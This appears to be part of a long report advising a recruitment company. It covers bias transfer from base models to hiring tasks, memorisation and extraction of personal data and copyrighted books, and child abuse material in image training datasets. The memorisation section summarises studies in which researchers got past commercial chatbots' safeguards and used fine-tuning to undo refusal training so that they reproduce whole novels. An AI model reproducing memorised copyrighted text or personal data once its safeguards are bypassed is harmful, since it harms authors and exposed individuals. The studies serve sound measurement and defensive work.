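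For gender, the correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models. The strength of the bias varied much more. In the larger Llama model, the average fell from 22.0 points in the intrinsic test to 9.9 with a zero-shot prompt. In the smaller one it fell from 36.9 to 27.8, and in Falcon only from 29.5 to 28.2. (Mistral's published zero-shot results are identical to those of the smaller Llama in every column, which looks like a copying error.)

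All of the improvement in the smaller Llama came from sentences with one possible answer, where the bias dropped from 27.7 points to 7.3. On the ambiguous sentences, it rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7. The multiple-choice format apparently helped the model use the grammar, but when the grammar didn't settle the answer, the stereotype was about as strong as before. This is a concern for anyone who wants a model to choose between two similar candidates.

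Sivakumar and colleagues then varied the examples in the prompt, using between 20 and 100. The correlation never fell below 0.90. The smaller Llama's average bias fell to 15.1 points with 100 anti-stereotypical examples that focused on the most biased occupations, and was 30.6 points with 100 stereotypical examples. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the average bias to 34.4 points, although the paper's text describes this as an improvement.

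For other traits, the team used a question set called BBQ-lite and a different measure, based on how often a model picks a group in answer to a negative question, such as who was rude. They report the results for the smaller Llama.

| Trait | Correlation, zero-shot | Correlation, three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Physical appearance | 0.81 | 0.79 |
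| Religion | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Nationality | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The figure for age is much weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on only two groups, old and not old, and a line always fits two points perfectly. Repeating the test with five random seeds adds little if each group's results stay close together. The figure for socioeconomic status may have the same problem, since the questions contrast rich people with poor people.

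Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim causation, but their results are harder to explain away than the correlations for fine-tuned models, because prompting involves no second training dataset from which a model could relearn a stereotype. If the prompt is neutral and the test has equal numbers of male and female pronouns, a consistent preference has to come from the model. It is still unproven that reducing the intrinsic score would reduce the bias in the task by a similar amount.

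### Asking the model to be fair

Many developers try to reduce bias by adding instructions to the prompt. The Apple team tested several methods. The table shows the average selection bias, in points, for three of the models, with the correlation in brackets.

| Addition to the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 (0.98) | 9.9 (0.94) | 28.2 (0.97) |
| An instruction to answer fairly | 25.8 (0.96) | 11.8 (0.94) | 29.7 (0.98) |
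| Neutral placeholders first, then the real terms | 5.7 (0.69) | 6.0 (0.88) | 18.0 (0.93) |
| "Most" people in each job are of the less usual gender | 9.3 (−0.47) | 18.1 (−0.74) | 12.3 (0.58) |
| "All" people in each job are of the less usual gender | 18.1 (−0.62) | 29.0 (−0.80) | 15.5 (0.87) |

Asking the models to be fair made little difference and made the bias slightly worse in two of them. Two methods that had the smaller Llama review its own answers also failed. Replacing the occupations with neutral placeholders, then asking again with the real terms, worked much better and reduced the size of the bias by more than a third in all three models. Sivakumar and colleagues count this as only a partial success because most of the correlations stayed high, but a job applicant is affected by the size of the bias rather than its correlation with an earlier test.

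Telling the model that the usual stereotypes are reversed is riskier. This reduced bias in the smaller Llama but nearly tripled it in the larger one, where the negative correlation shows that the model had begun to favour the opposite stereotypes. Such false statements would also be unsuitable for a hiring tool.

The team suggests that models with better reasoning respond better to these prompts, but the evidence for this is weak. The larger Llama had by far the best score on a reasoning test, yet with the placeholder method its correlation fell only to 0.88, while the smaller Llama's fell to 0.69.

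### Before and after instruction tuning

Almost every model available to companies through an interface has already had instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning to follow requests. Developers often try to reduce bias at the same stage. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two models before and after instruction tuning. The average intrinsic bias fell from 40.9 points to 34.1 in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon, and the pattern across occupations barely changed (ρ of 0.98 or more). Bias survived fine-tuning in these larger models, although the tuning data presumably contained little about gender and occupation.

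In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (August 2026), Fuentes and Mueller recorded the internal activity of three small models, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, as the models processed sentences from supposed experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and from supposed beginners. The difference between the two groups' average activity gave them a direction that represents expertise. This let them measure how far a model's activity pointed in that direction when a user mentioned being a woman, Hispanic or on a low income.

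One study used 2,000 questions about 20 occupations to compare each model before and after instruction tuning. Tuning generally raised the expertise scores but left the order of the demographic groups much the same. It also left the reading level of the answers roughly equal across race and gender, but it introduced an income gap: users who described themselves as high-income tended to get more complex answers. A developer's fine-tuning can therefore fail to remove an existing bias and can also add a new one.

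Fuentes and Mueller also ran a hiring test, which is closer to what a recruitment company does. They gave the instruction-tuned models 111 CVs for an IT job and changed the names to suggest that the applicant was a Black or white man or woman.

| Model | Lowest hiring rate of the four groups | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.6% | 95.5% |

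None of these differences is statistically significant. But with only 111 CVs, each of the smallest model's rates is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the test could easily have missed a gap of a few points. Llama approved nearly everyone, which left little room for a gap to appear.

Fuentes and Mueller argue that hidden biases could still affect hiring. When they artificially pushed the smallest model's activity towards expertise, its hiring rate rose from 50% to 75%, and pushing it the other way cut the rate to 25%. This shows that shifting the model's internal activity can change its decisions, but not that the natural differences between groups are large enough to do so. In that model, the four groups' average expertise scores ranged only from 34.9 to 35.1. The paper also contradicts itself about whether the internal signals differed by group in the hiring test. The main text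 says they did, but an appendix reports no significant differences.

### Why the results disagree

Model type probably isn't the main reason the results differ. Most of the negative results came from small masked models and the Apple results came from large causal ones, but the Apple team also changed the adaptation method, so its experiment can't separate the two effects. The team also cites 2022 work by Cao and colleagues, who fine-tuned both types of model and found little transfer in either.

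Whether a base model's biases reach an application depends partly on how the model is adapted. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights using new data, which can overwrite old associations or teach them again. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and adds no training data. A similar distinction appears in research on CLIP, a model that links images with text. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites earlier work in which CLIP's biases affected tasks done without further training, but notes that this work left open what happens when the model's internal representations are altered.

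Much of the remaining disagreement between studies comes from incompatible measurements. Steed and colleagues compared the probabilities of pronouns in short template sentences with errors in classifying whole biographies. A weak correlation between such different measures could mean that bias didn't transfer, or just that one test was a poor guide to the other. *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, argues that this problem affects the whole field. It concludes that many contradictory results can't be reconciled because of small differences in metrics, and that the most common measure of bias in base models doesn't predict fairness in the applications built on them.

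The Apple team fixed this by using the same measure for its intrinsic and extrinsic tests, but the two tests were nearly identical. Both used the same sentences, occupations and weights, so the high correlation of 0.94 partly reflects the test's consistency and doesn't predict how a CV-screening tool will behave.

Measurement problems can't explain everything, however. Steed's team used the same extrinsic test to compare a pretrained model with one that had random weights, and found nearly the same biases in both. That remains the best evidence that fine-tuning data can produce a bias without any contribution from the base model. But it comes from one small model and one task, and the base model had more influence in the task involving toxic comments.

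### What the recruitment company should expect

If the recruitment company prompts a model, it should expect the model's stereotypes along with its abilities. Adding an instruction to treat candidates equally gives little protection. Choosing a different model may do more. In the Apple tests, the larger Llama with no debiasing had about a third of the bias that the smaller one had after an instruction to be fair. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the company can't assume that the same figures apply to a model it would buy today, and it has to test its own tool.

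The company can test for bias by submitting the same CV under different names and comparing the scores. It should include many borderline candidates, since the Apple results suggest that stereotypes matter most when the evidence doesn't settle the answer. It should use its real prompt and repeat the test whenever the prompt or the supplier's model changes. If it finds a gap in scores that prompting can't fix, it will need the supplier's help, because only the supplier can change the model's weights. Other employers who use the same model may also be turning down the same people.

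The company's past hiring decisions become the main worry if it fine-tunes the model on them. If its clients used to prefer men for engineering jobs, the model can learn that preference from the records even if the base model was fair. Removing names and pronouns probably won't be enough, because a CV that mentions a women's football team or a girls' school still indicates the applicant's gender. Including equal numbers of men and women probably won't be enough either if the records still show the men getting the jobs.

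The company also has to consider the base model. If the company's records contain almost no applicants with Nigerian names, fine-tuning provides little data to change what the model already associates with those names. The image experiments suggest adding examples that contradict the suspected bias and retraining the whole network, which is expensive for a large model. Cheaper fine-tuning methods leave most of the original weights fixed, which is a reason for extra caution, although these studies didn't test them on hiring. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so a model fine-tuned to be fairer isn't necessarily safer overall.

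The company should run its name-swapping test on the base model with a simple prompt before fine-tuning, then repeat it on the finished tool with the same CVs. If the gap appears only in the finished tool, the company should check its own hiring records before blaming the supplier.

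## How personal data and copyrighted text are memorised and resurface

The recruitment company can look for bias by swapping the names on CVs. It needs different tests to find out whether its model could reproduce a stranger's phone number or a chapter of a novel, because that depends on memorisation, where a model's weights store particular training examples in a way that lets the model reproduce them.

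Suppose a chatbot gives an email address for an accountant called Priya Nair. The model may have memorised the address from a web page, inferred it because the prompt mentions her employer and most addresses there follow the same pattern, or invented an address that looks right but belongs to nobody. Memorising an address also differs from learning a general fact, such as that accountants sit professional exams, which a model picks up from thousands of documents and would still learn if any one of them were missing.

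If a model correctly guesses Nair's address, it exposes her just as much as if it had memorised the address, and an invented claim about her could do more damage than either. But removing her web page from the training data only prevents memorisation.

### Telling memorisation from a good guess

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To get the probability of a whole passage, researchers multiply the probabilities of its tokens:

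P(passage | prompt) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *qᵢ* is the probability of token *i* given the prompt and all the earlier tokens. The product shrinks quickly. Even if a model gave each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, it would produce the passage only about once in 200 attempts. A model that often reproduces 50 tokens of distinctive prose has therefore almost certainly trained on them.

Short or formulaic passages are harder to judge, because a good model can complete them without having seen them before. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by running the same test on text that the model can't have seen. OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, was given 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from later entries to continue. Over the next 10 tokens, it exactly matched 7.54% of the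 older passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. Over 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A low score doesn't rule out memorisation, though, since a different prompt might have produced the passage.

Guessing is a particular problem in research on personal data. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three multilingual models in 32 languages by prompting them with the text that came just before real email addresses and phone numbers in the training data. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. When an email address was completed successfully, the prompt had already given away about 90% of it on average, for example through the person's name. Many of the completed phone numbers followed a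 nearly identical fax number. When the researchers excluded prompts that overlapped heavily with the answer, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language.

This is a good reason to distrust headline counts of "leaked" addresses. However, the models are old and fairly small. The method also discards the many addresses that resemble their owners' names, even any that the model had memorised.

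Google's own tests also suggest that the problem has shrunk. Its first Gemma models memorised some data that *Gemma* (2024) classes as potentially personal, while *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) records no personal information in the outputs that counted as memorised. The rate was therefore too low for Google's tests to detect, though not necessarily zero.

### Why some passages stick

Each training step adjusts the model's weights to make that step's examples more probable. A passage that appears on a thousand websites is reinforced a thousand times, and training on the same dataset several times has the same effect. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), which varied how often excerpts from old books appeared in training, found that memorisation took more than a few repetitions and that each further repetition then increased it by less.

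The risk of memorisation also depends on the size of the dataset. *Hubble* (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data included certain inserted texts, such as biographies and passages from books. It found that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the data, so a model is more likely to memorise a password that appears once in a small dataset than once in a large one. Models could also forget sensitive text that appeared early in training and never again.

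Larger models generally memorise more, presumably because they have more weights to fit individual passages. But models of similar size can differ a lot, so the developer's choices evidently matter too. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) could recover about 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's novel *The Alchemist* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 5.8% from Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% from DeepSeek V1 67B.

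A model can memorise personal data without seeing it repeatedly. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) extracted email addresses that had appeared only once in their fine-tuning data. Someone whose details are on a single web page is at less risk than someone whose details are on many, but is still at some risk.

### What a large web dataset contains

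*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned image links from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022. Its creators meant it for research, but its licence allows commercial use. Nobody outside the companies that build commercial models knows which ones were trained on it. It overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, an earlier dataset used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

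In April 2025, the auditors took a random sample of 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million items. About a fifth of the images were no longer available. Software flagged possible personal data in the rest, and the auditors checked the results by eye because the software raised many false alarms. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

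To estimate how many real people's CVs and cover letters the dataset contains, the auditors ran a keyword search that led to 3,634 images. Of these, 805 showed a legible CV or cover letter that wasn't obviously fake. The auditors then looked for each person online and counted only those who matched the document on at least three details, such as job title and city. That left 168, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 in the full dataset. The true number is probably higher, because the search mainly covered English and left out anyone without a public profile. Some CVs disclosed a disability, the results of a background check or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

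CommonPool's creators tried to protect people by automatically blurring faces. To test this, the auditors ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 images and examined the 1,445 in which it found a face but the original software had not. Real people appeared in 854 of them. Extrapolated to the whole dataset, that is between 100 and 119 million images with faces that the software missed. Most of the missed faces were small and already blurry. Anyone who downloads the dataset can also turn off the automatic blurring.

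The audit shows that personal documents are in the data, not that any model has memorised them. Most of these images are probably too rare in a collection of this size for a model to memorise any particular one. But 20 of the 168 CVs had copies on several image-hosting sites, which makes them less rare than their owners would expect.

### How much of a book comes back

Early experiments recovered mostly short fragments of training text. In 2021, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of verbatim training sequences from a language model, including rare and sensitive ones. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output memorised text that included personal information.

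*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, depending on the model, the data and the procedure. The share also varies greatly between individual works. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of sequences in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

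They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from that collection, half chosen at random and half deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. Most models had memorised very little of most books. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel three models could reproduce in 50-token pieces, at different minimum probabilities of producing each piece in a single attempt.

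| Model | At least 1% likely | At least 10% likely | At least 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

All three had trained on Books3. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors in the lawsuit, the figure was below 0.4% for every model and every threshold. Someone recovering a book in 50-token pieces would already need half of it to use as prompts, so the method is useful for measuring memorisation but isn't a practical way to pirate novels. But the researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to generate almost the entire Harry Potter novel in one continuous run. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

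A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. If a passage has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared books in Llama's training data with newer books by the same authors, and found passages that were far too probable to be guesses but would still take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The 12.3% figure is more relevant to a deployer worried about its product's output, while the 68.5% figure bears on whether the weights themselves legally count as a copy, a question on which courts in different countries disagree.

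Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing books, but these have also failed. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered the following amounts of the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Had to get around safeguards first? |
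|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Most of the other attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, although Claude produced nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright. The attempt failed for all four models on a novel published after their training, as it should if the method detects memorisation. All four models now have successors, so these percentages don't show how current products behave.

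### Whether fine-tuning brings memorised text back

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for long passages from books. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested whether a customer's fine-tuning could undo this training. They measured the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in matching runs of at least five words, over 100 attempts for each excerpt. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36% across 81 books and never produced a matching run longer than 26 words.

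The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to write fiction, training them on novels by one author and testing them on books by others. Average coverage was 48.5%, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. A company could therefore make a model reproduce text from other people's books without fine-tuning it on any copyrighted material.

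The 48.5% overstates the problem, because 76.6% of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine words. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise studies that rely on such short matches. Liu and colleagues compared the books with unrelated text and found far fewer matches, but runs of 50 words or more are much better evidence of memorisation. These runs covered only about 3% of the text on average, but far more of some books, including 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o.

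The results for Llama 3.1 405B are the clearest, because Meta published the weights before and after instruction tuning. The base model's coverage reached 92.0%. Instruction tuning cut this to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Instruction tuning had made the memorised text harder to extract but hadn't removed it. Fine-tuning can therefore raise or lower the risk that memorised text resurfaces.

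Personal data can also become extractable some time after a model was trained on it. Borkar and colleagues trained models on text containing email addresses and checked at intervals which ones they could extract. The models forgot some addresses as training continued. Other addresses couldn't be extracted soon after the model was trained on them, but became extractable after it was trained on different text. These made up as much as a third of the memorised addresses. The trigger was usually text containing similar names. When the researchers removed such text and repeated the training, 167 of the 177 addresses no longer came out. Adding more people's details to the training data also increased the extraction of other people's details by up to 7.5 times.

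*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in six small models, deliberate fine-tuning without any real addresses raised the recovery of previously seen ones by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, recovery rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the addresses, but did not rise in a matched model that hadn't. This suggests that fine-tuning did more than make the models better at guessing, which should have improved both. However, the effect was much weaker when the link between a name and its answer was random, so the models probably still relied partly on familiar patterns.

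CVs are full of names and email addresses, the kind of text that triggered the effect in Borkar's experiments, although none of these researchers fine-tuned a model on CVs. The recruitment company should test for leaks after fine-tuning, even if its supplier has tested the base model, and look for other people's details as well as its applicants'.

### Who can apply each remedy

Most of the remedies are available only to the developer, or work best when the developer applies them.

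| Remedy | Developer | Company with downloaded weights | Company using an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | Yes | Only from its own fine-tuning data | Only if the supplier offers fine-tuning |
| Filter training data | Yes | Only its own fine-tuning data | Only if the supplier offers fine-tuning |
| Train with differential privacy | Yes | Only during its own fine-tuning | No |
| Filter outputs | Yes, if it hosts the model | Yes | Yes |
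| Unlearning | Yes | Yes, with enough expertise | No |

Because repetition makes memorisation more likely, removing duplicates is the obvious first step. *FOLD* (2026) describes removing near-duplicates as the dominant way to clean text datasets, but says it is hard to do for very large collections that keep growing. Deduplication also misses altered copies. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted sequences in a model's training data and measured how well they could later detect them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies of a sequence scored 0.90, and ten copies with four tokens changed in each scored 0.87. With about a third of the tokens changed, the score was still 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. A few well-placed changes were enough for copies to get past even strict deduplication.

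Filtering removes whole categories of data, such as pirated books or images of identity documents, but it has to recognise them first, and CommonPool's face-blurring shows how many a filter can miss. Excluded text can also enter through other sources that quote it. Microsoft didn't train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues (2025) could still extract four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were famous quotations that appear all over the web, including passages from the Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. Nothing unique to the book was extracted, so excluding it from the training data had apparently worked.

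Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies with a mathematical guarantee. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one record. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible resulting models,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ.

The constants ε and δ set the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values protect people better. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding Nair's record can't make any outcome more than about 2.7 times as likely. Developers usually provide the guarantee by limiting how much any single example can change the weights and then adding random noise.

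Google trained a whole model with the method from the start, and its tests, reported in *VaultGemma* (2025), detected no memorisation. However, the model is less useful than comparable models trained normally. The guarantee also weakens when the same information appears in several records. If Nair's phone number is in five of them, the 2.7 becomes *e*⁵, or about 148. If the recruitment company fine-tunes such a model without the method, the guarantee does not cover its own applicants' data.

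An output filter is the one remedy that every deployer can use. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Google's filter stopped Gemini from reciting several well-known books. But a filter for books needs something to compare the output with, and the recruitment company has no copy of its supplier's training data. If it blocked everything that looks like a phone number, its tool couldn't summarise a candidate's contact details.

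Filters that look for exact copies miss close ones. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed that such a filter could fail to catch memorised text that a model had slightly changed. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had this weakness. The problem persists in Gemma 3, where Google's tests showed roughly 24 times as much approximate as exact memorisation.

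Unlearning tries to remove information from a finished model, typically by running training in reverse so that the unwanted text becomes less probable. Its main weakness is that it changes the weights only slightly. Companies often compress a model before using it by rounding each weight to one of a few values, which can erase these changes. For example, a weight that unlearning moves from 0.31 to 0.33 might be rounded to 0.3 either way.

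Compressing a model can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In *QUAIL* (2026), compression to 4 bits per weight in some cases restored 80% or more of that knowledge, because over 99.9% of weights were rounded to the same value as before unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier result of up to 83% and notes that researchers normally test the uncompressed model straight after unlearning, so they would miss the problem. Several teams have proposed unlearning methods designed to survive compression, but *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) still describes many existing methods as vulnerable.

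Ordinary fine-tuning can also reverse unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made a model forget answers to business questions, then brought them back by fine-tuning it on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. A supplier could therefore honestly report that it had removed someone's data, and a customer could later restore it by accident. Even so, in the experiments by Li and colleagues, putting the model through explicit unlearning first sharply reduced the recovery of email addresses.

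The most reliable way to remove a record is to retrain the model without it, but this is far too expensive to do for every request. Retraining can also expose other records. When Borkar and colleagues retrained models without certain people's email addresses, they could extract other people's addresses that had not been extractable before.

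## Child sexual abuse material in training data and its effects on later models

Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, so a developer that collects images from the web may hold illegal files before it trains a model. Public discussion often mixes up three claims. The first is that training datasets contain CSAM, and there is strong evidence for this. The second is that training on it harms the children it depicts, which is mainly a moral argument. The third is that training on it causes models to produce new abuse images, which is plausible but unproven, partly because testing it directly would be illegal.

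### What Stanford found in LAION-5B

The best-known evidence comes from *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), which examined LAION-5B, a dataset used in training Stable Diffusion. David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the dataset, distributed more than five billion web links with captions but no images, so developers who train on it have to download the images themselves.

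In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel explains how he searched the dataset lawfully. His team sent links to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching service, which fetches the images itself. The first sample produced no matches, so the team scanned entries that seemed more likely to be illegal. It sent the resulting matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff are allowed to view such images, and they removed false matches. The team used the confirmed matches to help decide what to scan next. For images not in any database, Thiel used a classifier from Thorn and sent its top results to the same charity. The researchers viewed no abuse images themselves, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

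404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that Thiel found 3,226 suspected items and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. That is about one confirmed item for every 5.8 million entries in the dataset.

Thiel considers this a minimum. About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked, and abuse images probably disappear from the web faster than other images. Fingerprints also identify only images already found and catalogued. His "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times as high.

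LAION (2024) compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian charity and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), as well as a list from Thiel, and found 2,236 matches. LAION calls this an upper bound, not a minimum, because more than half of the links were probably dead. That is a reasonable argument about how many illegal images somebody could still download, but it has little bearing on what Stable Diffusion learned from, since the images may well have been online when its developers collected them. LAION's search also relied on exact fingerprints, which stop matching if anyone alters the file at all, and it couldn't find images that the organisations had never seen. Thiel's description of the count as a minimum is therefore better for judging what went into the models.

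Other datasets may have the same problem. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Thiel's team had scanned only LAION. The team could scan it only because LAION had published its list of links. Thiel suspects that models with secret training data are affected too, to varying degrees.

### Why nobody could recall the copies

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. In its first statement, LAION (2023) emphasised that it provided only links and had developed its own filters. But its leaders had discussed the risk of collecting CSAM as early as 2021, according to public chat messages that 404 Media found. Thiel believes LAION could have removed every *known* abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had worked with a child protection organisation.

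LAION complained that it learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication. It argues that Stanford should have warned it earlier, as security researchers normally do when they find a dangerous flaw.

If LAION had deleted only the few thousand links to abuse images from its dataset, anyone with the old version could have found those links by comparing it with the new one. Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version released in August 2024, instead omits about 65 million entries, nearly all of them lawful, so that a comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal. Someone who still has the old dataset can clean it by deleting everything that is missing from the new one. LAION can only urge people to do this, because it doesn't control their copies.

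Thiel thought most of the harm came from the models rather than the dataset. His main concern was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator that Runway released in 2022. Stability AI paid for the computing power, and the model was trained on a broad, lightly filtered selection from LAION-5B. Stability AI says it didn't release that version and that it filtered the data for later ones.

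Thiel recommended in December 2023 that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safety measures. The original model stayed on Hugging Face until August 2024, when Runway removed it and described this as a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The removal came shortly after Hugging Face received an inquiry for IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) about why it was still hosting the model. The article reports that the model had more than six million downloads in the previous month, and that it and hundreds of derivatives were still available elsewhere.

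By then Runway could not withdraw the model. People could run their copies offline, upload them again under other names or fine-tune them into new models. Thiel thought there were probably thousands of these new models. Because records of base models are patchy, a company that builds an image application today might be using one of them without knowing it.

### How Amazon's reports became an "AI flood"

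Technology companies in the United States report suspected CSAM to a clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in the first half of that year, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports. The article's headline described AI-generated abuse images as "flooding the internet".

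Six months later, Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) provided the explanation. Amazon had been scanning data collected to train its AI models and removing suspect files before training. The scanning software checked for matches with known images of real victims. None of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated material, a company spokesperson said, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). At least 78% of the supposed surge in reports therefore did not involve AI-generated images.

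Most of it wasn't CSAM either. Amazon had set its software to flag even doubtful matches. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon later gave the results of a human review covering all of 2025:

| Amazon's scans of AI training data in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Files flagged, removed and reported | 1,098,047 |
| False positives, later retracted | 1,093,671 |
| Confirmed CSAM | 4,376 |

Only about one in 250 files the software flagged was a real abuse image. If that rate was constant through the year, the 380,000 reports behind the headline included roughly 1,500 such images.

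Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied how companies report this material, blamed the reporting form as well as Amazon. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the form has a single box labelled "Generative AI". Companies tick it for an image that a model generated, a user's attempt to generate one, or an old photograph in a training dataset. NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies used the box in different ways, yet it published the totals without a breakdown. The Times ran a correction the next day, but Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that it mentioned only generated images and attempts to generate them, so readers were still not told that most of the reports came from scans of training data. A press release for a Senate bill later cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated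 material was spreading.

NCMEC replied that it was already working on a more detailed reporting system, which would take several years. But it said a better form would achieve little if companies chose not to fill it in. Amazon's reports hadn't included the files or even their fingerprints, and NCMEC said it had learned of the false positives only a week before it replied. Amazon, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, said in its defence that scans of training data can't provide as much detail as tools that monitor consumer services.

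NCMEC's complaint about the missing information is fair, but Pfefferkorn is right that, before publishing the total, it could have asked why one company's reports had jumped about 25-fold. Amazon's defence is weaker. A scan of web data may not identify an offender, but Amazon could have explained where its reports came from. Its low threshold made sense for cleaning a dataset, where the developer loses only one harmless picture to a false alarm. It is much harder to justify sending every alarm to an organisation that has to help police find abused children.

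NCMEC has since broken down the 1.5 million AI-related reports from 2025. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of them, which contained nothing that investigators could act on. The rest included more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data and more than 7,000 about users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images.

AI-generated abuse images are still a growing problem. According to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, the IWF identified 6,310 of them in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures count images rather than reports, and they are far smaller than those in the 2025 headlines.

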